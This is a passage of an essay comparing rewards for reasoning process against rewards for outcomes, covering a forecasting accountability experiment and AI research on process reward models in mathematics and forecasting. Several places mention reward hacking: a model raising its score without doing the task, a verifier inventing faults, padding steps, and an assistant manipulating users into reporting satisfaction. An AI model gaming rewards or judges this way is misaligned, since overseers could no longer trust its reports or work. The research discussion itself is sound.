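One of those nine experiments, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), avoided most of the limits of a laboratory study. It took place during the last season of the IARPA forecasting tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest worked in teams. The season had 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014. Volunteers could revise their forecasts until a question closed.

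All three groups first took the same 90-minute online course, called CHAMPS KNOW after the initials of its ten guidelines. One guideline is to look for comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often such events happen. Others cover updating forecasts as time passes, reviewing past mistakes, and understanding the goals and constraints of powerful people.

Chang and colleagues then told each group how it would be judged. The outcome group was to be as accurate as possible, using whatever method worked. The process group was told that it would be scored on the quality of its forecasting process and that bad luck on a question would not hurt its members' scores. The hybrid group would be scored equally on process and accuracy.

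The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched three earlier seasons of data for habits that predicted accuracy, and settled on four for people working alone:

- how many forecasts they made per question
- how many links they put in each explanation
- how often they clicked on news stories on the site
- how many "key comments" they wrote, meaning explanations that they marked as especially useful

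Chang and colleagues gave each habit equal weight, an approach they took from Dawes. The forecasters knew roughly how the score worked but not which habits it counted, which made the score harder to game.

The other half came from peer ratings of usefulness and technique. Karvetski and colleagues later found that these ratings were only weakly related to the accuracy of single forecasts. Trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated the key comments without seeing who had written them. Each comment had almost 11 raters on average, and Chang and colleagues corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient.

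A developer would find it hard to get a process reward with a much stronger basis than this one. Past outcomes had determined which habits to count, many trained readers judged the writing, and the guidelines came from a course that had improved accuracy in earlier seasons.

### Less accurate but more persuasive

To compare the groups, Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts and calculated the Brier score of the average, on the 0-to-2 scale. They also recorded how often reading a key comment led a rater to change their own forecast.

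| Group | Brier score of the pooled forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The process group's pooled forecast was significantly less accurate than either of the other groups'. On a yes-or-no question, its score is equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of about 59%, compared with about 63% for the outcome group. The difference is modest, but it is the opposite of what most of the laboratory research found.

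Chang and colleagues expected the process group to do well early in the season, when guidelines would protect people from common errors, and to fall behind as the outcome group learned from experience. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. The lead of the outcome group's pooled forecast grew as each question approached its closing date, and it also grew over the season. The growth over the season was clear in the plain gap between forecast and outcome, but only marginal in the Brier score, which is the safer measure.

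Differences between individual forecasters were smaller. The average member of the process group scored 0.018 worse than the average member of the outcome group. That difference was barely significant, and the raw difference was not significant. Individuals in the hybrid group were as accurate as those in the outcome group.

It may seem odd that the process group's pooled forecast trailed by 0.053 when its members trailed by only 0.018. The explanation could be that its members made similar mistakes. For any group forecasting the same event,

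average squared error of the members = squared error of their average forecast + spread of their forecasts.

If two groups have equally accurate members, the group whose forecasts vary more will have the better average, because more of its errors cancel out. The process group's forecasts may therefore have been more alike, possibly because its members received the same examples of good reasoning each month. This is only an inference, since Chang and colleagues calculated the individual and pooled scores somewhat differently. But a developer who rewards one style of reasoning could run into the same problem when averaging many attempts by a model.

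The process group was more persuasive. Its key comments were about 30% more likely than the outcome group's to make a reader change a forecast. In one example, a forecaster listed military, economic and political obstacles to a no-fly zone over Syria, and a reader lowered their forecast of one from 30% to 15%. No zone was announced, so the change improved the reader's score.

Across all the groups, 85% of such changes improved the reader's accuracy. The process group's comments therefore helped readers more often, though the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer was in. This would be useful to an organisation that wants its members to learn from each other. But a reader who took persuasiveness as a sign of the writer's accuracy would have tended to trust the less accurate group.

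Readers also rated the process group's comments higher, by 0.17 points on the five-point scale. According to *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, the appendix to the tournament paper, this was largely because the comments were longer and applied more of the course's concepts. The difference between the groups almost disappeared once the analysis controlled for those two features.

### Why rewarding a good habit might not help

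With each forecast, forecasters could tick which of the ten guidelines they had used. People who ticked more guidelines were more accurate, and this relationship was about equally strong in all three groups. The process group had the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines but was the least accurate.

People may have ticked boxes for show. The appendix's argument against this is that the relationship between ticks and accuracy held steady, whereas meaningless ticks would not predict accuracy. But the relationship could also hold if only the extra ticks were meaningless. Suppose one forecaster normally uses one guideline and a more careful colleague uses three. If each ticks one more box to improve their score, without thinking any differently, they report two and four. The careful forecaster still ticks more boxes and is still more accurate, so the relationship within the group is unchanged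 even though the extra ticks improved nobody's forecasts.

This would also help explain why process forecasters did worse than outcome forecasters who ticked the same number of boxes. The gap was 0.098 in standardised Brier scores, and each additional guideline ticked was associated with an improvement of 0.040. Empty ticks could account for the whole gap only if process forecasters added about two and a half of them to each forecast. Forecasters across all groups ticked an average of just 1.6 boxes per forecast, so something else probably made process forecasters less accurate too.

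One reason may be that the habits were signs of a good forecaster more than causes of good forecasts. Someone who follows a subject closely will click on news stories and revise often. Paying people to click and revise gets them to do more of both, but doesn't necessarily make them follow the subject more closely. The same could apply to the links in an explanation, which an interested forecaster collects while researching and a less interested one can add afterwards.

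*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that accurate forecasts correlated significantly with ticks for only one of the guidelines, the use of comparison classes. A reader who gives credit for applying the whole course will therefore reward many things that do little for accuracy, and displaying them takes time away from the forecast.

Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability discouraged people from experimenting. Someone who has followed the approved method has an excuse when a forecast fails, and less reason to try another. The outcome group had learned the same guidelines but could drop any that didn't work. This explanation fits the way the outcome group's lead grew, though Chang and colleagues did not directly observe anyone experimenting.

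The groups also received different feedback. The outcome group got accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened on each question, but got its process scores monthly and its detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended. The outcome group may therefore have improved because it had better information about its mistakes, rather than because it was aiming for accuracy. This hardly matters when choosing between the two rewards, since rewarding accuracy automatically provides that information. It matters more if a developer could show a system its accuracy while rewarding its process, which this experiment did not properly test.

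The results could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI training. The forecasters were volunteers, and a monthly score probably changed their behaviour only slightly. Reinforcement learning changes a model directly and repeatedly, so the model could exploit a flawed score much further and discover the hidden criteria by trial and error. But training can also score every step a model writes, which is far more detailed guidance than the process group received.

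### Doubts about the tournament

Chang and colleagues tested only one version of each kind of accountability, and they acknowledge that better guidelines or faster, more specific feedback might have helped the process group. The peer ratings were new that year, so for the first three months the process group received scores only for their behaviour, along with examples of highly rated comments. The sample feedback letter for process forecasters in *Supplementary Examples and Analyses* also begins with a statement that their judges will look at "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", followed by an explanation of the process score. This is probably a mistake, but if the real letters contained it, some forecasters may have misunderstood their task.

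The process group also had a higher dropout rate. Among people working alone, 78% of the process group stayed for the season, compared with 86% of the outcome group. Chang and colleagues don't say how this difference affected the comparison, and it could have favoured either group, depending on who left.

They also scored a group that was accountable for neither process nor outcome. Its pooled score was 0.411, far worse than any of the three main groups, and from this they estimate that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability. The estimate is weak because they did not draw this group at random from the same volunteers. Its members joined through media coverage, used a separate website, and received no training or feedback. The comparison suggests that grading people's process may still be better than no accountability, but it can't separate the effect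 of accountability from the other differences between the groups.

The setting also suited outcome accountability. The forecasters faced more than 130 questions with clear answers, most of which arrived within months, so they had the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning. Someone forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years would not get that feedback. Chang and colleagues think that process accountability may work best where standard practice reliably leads to good results. But they add that the more precisely someone can specify such a practice, the easier it is to hand the job to an algorithm.

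The hybrid group probably offers the most useful lesson for design. Its individual members were about as accurate as the outcome group's, and its comments were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. In this experiment, adding a process score to an accuracy score reduced accuracy only slightly, and by less than replacing the accuracy score did.

### Teaching a process without grading it

Good forecasting methods may still be useful. The Good Judgment Project also randomly chose which forecasters received training, which tests the effect of teaching a process. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training in probability improved accuracy in the first two seasons. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years.

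Kokotajlo considers whether the training worked simply by making people take the task more seriously. Trained forecasters made more forecasts per question, but the training also seems to have improved their accuracy directly.

In the 2017 experiment, however, an outcome group that had skipped the course had a pooled score of 0.269, about the same as the trained outcome group's 0.277. Averaging a few hundred forecasts removes many individual errors, so it may have hidden the benefit of training. Either way, the course does not explain why the trained outcome group was more accurate than the process group, since both had taken it.

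Grading forecasters on whether they use comparison classes gives them a reason to find a precedent even when a question has no good one, whereas forecasters who were only taught the method can ignore it in those cases.

Teaching a process doesn't always help, either. Intelligence agencies teach *structured analytic techniques*, which are set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. A supervisor can then check the table cell by cell, much as a process reward model checks steps.

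In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the technique by asking analysts to judge the probability of several hypotheses. Analysts who had trained in the technique and used it were better at assessing how useful each piece of information was. But their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts from the same cohort who used no particular method, and less likely to add up to 100% when they should have. Einhorn's doctors had shown much the same pattern.

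Simple arithmetic helped much more, and it didn't require anyone to reason better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

In a study published in 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. The trained analysts did not follow all of its steps. The technique is mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but the evidence that it did so was mixed. There was also some sign that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate. These tests were small and used artificial problems, and the technique might do better in a long investigation, where an analyst could forget a hypothesis altogether.

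Forecasting training may have done better because it tells people to start from how often similar events have happened. The standard table has no place for that number, so an unlikely explanation with little evidence against it can come out ahead of a common one. A supervisor who graded only the cells would give full marks to an analyst who filled them in correctly but gave the wrong probability.

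## Rewarding reasoning steps in mathematics, where steps can be checked

Someone who knows algebra can usually show whether a line follows from the one above, whereas nobody can prove that an analyst has filled in a cell of a hypothesis table correctly. A line that doesn't follow usually makes the answer wrong. An evaluator in mathematics therefore has much less need to judge reasoning by how expert it looks. If rewarding reasoning makes answers more accurate anywhere, it should do so in mathematics. AI developers have been testing this since 2022.

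### Similar answers and sounder steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems with whole-number answers, and measured two kinds of error. The answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, according to human annotators. For example, one problem was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

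All the systems started from the same language model, which had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some learned by imitating the worked solutions in GSM8K, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision because those solutions show every step. Others saw five worked examples and then trained on whichever of their own attempts reached the right answer. The researchers also trained two reward models, one to predict whether the final answer was right and one to predict how people would judge each step. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

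| Training | How it chose a solution | Answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct attempts | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own correct attempts | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
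| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising the steps had little effect on the accuracy of the answers but made the working much more accurate. The paper's headline result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two systems that were not trained on step labels, so it doesn't show the effect of labelling steps. The 14.0% is from PaLM, an earlier and larger Google model that was given only examples in its prompt. The system that scored 3.4% was trained to imitate human solutions and then trained with a reward model based only on whether answers were right. Another system, trained on people's verdicts on each step, scored 3.8%. Annotators checked just 200 solutions per system and often disagreed, so 3.4% and 3.8% are effectively the same.

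A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct had evidently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the right answer and comparing it with the one given. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other tasks a bad step may help produce the rewarded outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

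Sounder reasoning also improved accuracy when systems could decline problems. When a system trained by imitation could decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, its answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. For a system trained on its own correct attempts, the reduction was only threefold. A reward model's confidence is probably more reliable when the steps it scores have some connection to the answer.

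### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

The result most often cited for process supervision came from OpenAI about six months later. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 and a harder problem set called MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or ambiguous, stopping at the first bad step. The process reward model learned to predict these labels, and it scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten is at 30% instead, the score drops to 0.25.

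For each of 500 test problems, a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers, a difference of 29 problems.

The solver was the same in both cases, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train it by reinforcement learning. Their experiment therefore mainly shows that step labels produce a better model for judging existing solutions. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI says it trained a model by rewarding each correct step, but the evaluation it describes is the same selection among finished solutions. This is at best indirect evidence for the premise that good reasoning still goes with right answers once the reasoning is rewarded.

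Selecting from 1,860 solutions does put some pressure on the reward model, because a weak one is likely to give a few bad solutions high scores. On the easiest problems, the answer-trained reward model picked slightly worse solutions as the number of candidates grew, while the step-trained one did not. But the solver that wrote the candidates had never been trained to score well with the reward model.

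The step-trained reward model made mistakes too. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Each bag starts with one ball of each of five colours, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted a solution's plausible but wrong claim that five of the 30 outcomes are favourable, one for each colour, which gives 1/6. Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so the correct answer is 1/3.

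The two reward models were also trained on different data. The answer-trained one had over ten times as many solutions, while people had labelled steps mostly in wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of the human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Training on step labels still gave clearly better results. Marking a solution correct only if the large model accepted every step worked better than checking the final answer, presumably because answer checking gives credit to solutions that are right by accident. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions picked by the large process reward model were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the answer-trained model.

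OpenAI's labellers could see the correct final answer, and DeepMind's could see a complete reference solution, so none of this work tests an evaluator who judges reasoning without knowing whether the final answer is correct.

### Where step labels come from

Human labels are expensive, and even in mathematics people have to decide what counts as a good step. Uesato and colleagues asked labellers to find the first step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the solution. Lightman and colleagues also asked whether each step made progress. When labellers could steer solutions themselves, some got stuck in long series of reasonable remarks that did not advance the solution.

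A cheaper method needs only an answer key. It relies on the same sampling that Du and colleagues used to measure a step's usefulness. If a model finishes the solution K times from step t, then

value of step t = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / K.

Suppose a model must add the even numbers from 2 to 20, which total 110. It first writes that there are ten of them, and seven of eight continuations from there reach 110. It then writes that their average is 10, when it should be 11. Now only two of eight continuations correct the error and reach 110, while the rest carry it forward. The drop in value from 0.875 to 0.25 locates the mistake without anyone reading the solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is an early example of automating step labels.

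This is outcome supervision spread over the steps. The only information about the truth comes from the answer key, and sampling distributes credit among the steps. The labels measure how useful a step is to a particular solver, not whether it is valid. A false step gets a high value if the solver routinely corrects it, and a valid step gets a low one if the solver can't finish the problem. The estimates are also noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the typical error is about 18 percentage points.

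Some developers combine a step's validity with the solution's eventual success in a single reward. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a reward model to predict a label for the step itself plus a discounted credit if the solution goes on to reach the right answer.

An AI judge can label steps without an answer key. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes reward models that read a solution and write a verdict on each step, then on the whole solution. One version also gives reasons before each step's verdict. This method could in principle work on problems nobody has solved, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the judge. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models mostly did not generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did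 worse than general language models asked to criticise each step.

A program can check a reasoning step if the step has a precise enough form. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a learned judge of steps brings back two weaknesses that developers had avoided by checking answers mechanically: a model can game the judge, and nobody can see how the judge decides. A program that recomputes 10 × 11 has neither problem, but it can't check whether multiplying was the right step.

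### How much harder it is to learn from answers alone

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final answers doesn't take far more data than learning from scores on each step. This holds even though a single score of zero on a 20-step solution doesn't show where the error is.

They treat an attempt as a series of H steps, each with its own true reward, and the outcome as the sum of those rewards. The learner sees every step's reward under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. A shopper who knows what they bought on many supermarket trips, but only the total for each, can still work out the price of milk if the baskets overlap in enough different ways. Similarly, the learner can find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then use them as if it had observed them.

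With n recorded attempts, the error in the estimated value of any new way of behaving is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. To find C, take each step that the new behaviour might choose in each situation, and divide how often it does so by how often the recorded attempts did. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new behaviour relies on a step that the data contain only rarely, C is large.

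The amount of data needed for a given precision therefore grows in proportion to C, as it does under process supervision, but it can also grow with the cube of H, the number of steps. Jia and colleagues call the two methods equally difficult "up to polynomial factors", which means the gap between them can be large but cannot grow exponentially with the number of steps. For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000, though this is an upper limit and the amount of data actually needed may be much lower.

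The proof assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and the guarantee is useful only if C is modest. The second condition is a problem for language models. In a maze, many routes pass through the same junction, so data from one route help to judge another. For a language model, the situation is usually everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word have no later situations in common. Suppose each of 20 steps is a choice between two options and the recorded attempts chose at random. C is 2 if the situation is just the step number, but about a million if it is the whole text, because any particular solution turns up on average once in 2²⁰ attempts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem in discussing DPO, a method of training on preferences. They write that when each token is a step, coverage of situations essentially becomes coverage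 of whole attempts, and the exponential saving disappears.

Their main theorem also concerns previously collected data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that gather data as they go, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models, and proves an exponential gap between feedback on outcomes and feedback on each step. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether step labels are worth their cost for language models, but it suggests that they help most when a learner must find a long solution that it rarely finds by chance.

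The second main result of Jia and colleagues is relevant to step labels made by sampling. They show that rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success, leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome. Rewarding each step by the chance of success itself may lead to different behaviour. Suppose a solver starts with a 50% chance and three steps take it to 75%, 75% and 100%. The advantages are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5, while the chances add up to 2.5. If the solver inserts three idle remarks while its chance is 75%, the advantages still add up to 0.5, but the chances add up to 4.75, so using the chances as rewards would encourage padding.

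These results apply to true step rewards that add up to the outcome, and may not hold for rewards based on how sound a step seems to an evaluator.

### DeepSeek's two decisions

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, published in early 2025, without rewarding individual steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from DeepSeek's report, lists process reward models among the approaches that failed early. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model learns to raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Retraining the reward model to keep up, DeepSeek concluded, would complicate training.

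*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, describes such hacking with a reward model for helpfulness, so the worry had some basis in practice. But the account of process reward models only explains why one developer abandoned an attempt to use them. It doesn't compare two finished systems, and two of the three objections are weaker in mathematics than elsewhere.

Answer rewards later worked very well for problems with short answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), also at DeepSeek, write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that within a year these rewards took language models from poor performance to near-perfect scores on competitions such as AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers. They explain that they returned to grading the reasoning because a request to prove a theorem usually has no final answer to check, and because models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs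 and declared them correct.

Shao and colleagues began by training a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to rate whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores.

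The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Provided it keeps to the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons).

A model that submits a worthless proof and calls it perfect scores 0. If it submits the same proof but correctly explains why the proof fails, it scores 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier. They ran it on each new proof many times, confirmed the faults it reported with further checks, and used the results as new labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labelling.

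Given a lot of computing time to write, check and revise its proofs, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judgment of the verifier used to train the model.

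This is good evidence that a model can get better at reasoning by training on marks for its reasoning, if the marks come from a checker that people have calibrated against real mathematical judgments and that keeps improving. It is weaker evidence that such marks improve a separate answer. In a proof, the reasoning is itself the answer, and the reward does not score any rough working that came before it.

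### Three comparisons from 2026

More recent experiments have compared the rewards directly, and they report answers and steps separately. Their results for accuracy disagree.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first taught a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program could find and check each claim. They then rewarded both correct answers and correct claims, giving more weight to whichever kind of claim the model was getting wrong most often. The baseline went through the same first stage but was then rewarded only for correct answers. On GSM8K, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the baseline answered 76.0% of problems correctly, and the version also rewarded for correct claims answered 76.3%. That difference would be about four problems on GSM8K's standard test, which has 1,319.

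The reasoning steps improved far more. The share of arithmetic claims that were correct rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. The final answer matched the trace's own conclusion 88.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the baseline. Since 76.0% of the baseline's final answers were correct, at least 13.9% of its outputs gave a correct answer that their own reasoning didn't support, and it is unclear where those answers came from.

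Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in chess, where an engine can check a model's claims about a position. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1 either on moves alone or with checked claims. Both versions picked the best move about 54% of the time on positions from 1,000 unseen puzzles. The model's final choice matched the move it had itself rated highest in 31% of positions after training on moves alone, compared with 98.5% after training with checked claims.

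Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found that step rewards also improved the answers. For each of about 16,000 problems, they had GPT-5 write several solutions, separated those with right answers from those with wrong ones, and had GPT-5 compare the two groups to produce a list of criteria. The criteria describe good moves, known pitfalls and exceptional insights. During training, a smaller AI judge matched each criterion to a step, and the model received the resulting marks in addition to the usual reward for a right answer. The researchers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests.

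| Reward | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Answers only (DAPO, the strongest answer-only method tested) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Answers plus a rubric score for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Training with marks for individual steps gained about three points over training with one mark for the whole solution. One reason may be that a single mark misjudges many steps. In a sample of about 1,000 solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model, 18% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and half of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A single mark also seems to have encouraged superficial self-checking. The model trained that way used about 25 self-correction phrases per solution, compared with one before training and 15 with step marks.

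The gain over answer-only training is harder to interpret. GPT-5 is much stronger than the models being trained, and its criteria were specific to each problem, so the rubrics contained some of its knowledge of how to solve them. It also had information about which solutions had reached the right answer. An outcome-blind judge with a general checklist would have neither advantage. The method also depended on a correction that compares each step's marks across attempts at the same problem. Without it, average accuracy fell to 56.8%, below plain answer-based training, and the model eventually wrote its solutions as a single step.

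Xie and colleagues' evidence about the soundness of the steps comes from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. In one attempt at each problem, the model trained with step marks produced 14 solutions (46.7%) in which the answer and every step were right. The model trained with whole-solution marks produced 10 out of the 29 that the judge could read (34.5%). Chance could easily account for a gap of four problems. The AIME accuracy figures average 32 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck in individual attempts, but they still cover only 30 problems. OlympiadBench is a better guide because it has 674 problems. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% with step marks and 67.8% with answer-only training, a difference of about 36 problems.

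The largest gain in accuracy came from the smallest model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and varied only the reward. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. On all 1,319 test problems, the model scored 63.7% when trained with the process reward alone and 53.8% with the outcome reward alone, which depended only on the answer. Before training, it scored 33.1% when answering without any reasoning. Models trained on mixtures of the two rewards scored in between, except that the one with 10% process and 90% outcome reward scored 49.3%, lower than with either reward alone. They ran each version only once and caution that the differences are only indicative.

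Their process reward also partly rewarded the outcome. The last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so a model that matches every step has also matched the answer.

According to the abstract, process rewards gave more valid reasoning, but the paper's own measurements suggest the opposite. An AI judge rated traces for 45 of the problems and found 22% valid after process-only training, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 56% before any training. The process-only model wrote far more steps than the problems needed, often repeating and sometimes contradicting itself. Although it was trained to match the reference steps, only 64% of its steps did, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model. Adding 10% of outcome reward raised the share of valid traces to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The exact shares are uncertain because the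 judge saw only 45 problems, but the results show that more accurate answers don't always come with better reasoning.

| Comparison | Right answers, outcome reward only | Right answers, with step rewards | Effect on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 0.6 billion, GSM8K | 76.0% | 76.3% | Correct arithmetic rose from 66% to 91% |
| Xie and colleagues, 8 billion, six tests | 67.3% | 72.5% | Correct steps rose from 81% to 85%, compared with whole-solution marks |
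| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5 billion, GSM8K | 53.8% | 63.7% | Valid traces fell from 40% to 22% |

Sparse feedback may explain part of the disagreement about accuracy. Group relative policy optimisation, which Kim's and Palandye's teams both used, learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes five attempts, as in Palandye's experiment, all five fail 77% of the time, and rewarding only the answers then gives it nothing to learn from. Step rewards can still distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a nonsensical one. A model that already succeeds fairly often has less to gain from them, and the answer-only model in Kim's experiment reached 76%. This explanation would also fit Xie and colleagues' finding that step marks had the largest advantage over whole-solution marks on the problems that needed the longest solutions.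 But the three experiments differ in so many other ways that it remains a guess.

The premise about rewarding reasoning thus holds fairly well in mathematics. Accuracy rose or stayed level when programs or well-informed judges graded the steps and the answer still counted toward the reward. Palandye's process-only result shows that even matching a correct solution step by step can be a poor proxy for good reasoning when nothing else is rewarded.

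### What the strongest systems are rewarded for

None of these papers documents the rewards used to train the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that lead the field in late 2026. The 2026 comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek described its proof-grading reward in November 2025. The papers therefore don't establish whether the leading systems use the same formula or have stayed with answer checking.

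We also can't tell from their mathematical results how the systems were trained. A system could produce a valid proof after training on short answers, graded proofs, computer-checked proofs, or some mixture. Computer checking would even blur the distinction between rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes, because the developer gives a single score for the finished proof, but the program accepts it only if every step is valid.

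## Rewarding reasoning by rubric in forecasting and other open questions

Nobody can prove that a step in a political forecast is right. A forecaster might argue that a coalition will hold because its members fear an election, but it could hold for another reason. Forecasting is therefore closer than mathematics to the work of the clinicians and analysts whom psychologists studied. To train a forecasting model, a developer can wait to see what happens or have a judge mark the model's reasoning against a rubric. Researchers tried both approaches in 2025 and 2026.

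### How many outcomes it takes to recognise a good forecaster

Suppose that every event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% each time, and a slightly worse one says 60%. When an event happens, the better forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't happen, the better forecaster's score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The better forecaster's average lead is therefore

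0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The lead on a single question typically varies around this average by about 0.092, or nine times the lead itself. Averaging over n questions divides that variation by √n. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the lead has to be about 2.8 times the remaining variation, so

n = (2.8 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660.

After 100 questions, the better forecaster would still be tied with or behind the worse one about one time in six. If the worse forecaster said 65% instead of 60%, it would take about 2,600 questions to tell the two apart.

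Nikos Bosse's 2023 simulation, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, found that 100 questions are often too few to separate a perfect forecaster from a noisy one. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that distinguishing a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

Luck also affects training. Suppose a model makes two attempts at one of these 70% questions and forecasts 70% and 95%. Seven times in ten the event happens, and the overconfident forecast scores better by 0.0875. The other three times it scores worse by 0.4125. On average it scores worse by 0.0625, so training on enough questions will lead the model to prefer 70%, even though most individual questions reward the 95% forecast more.

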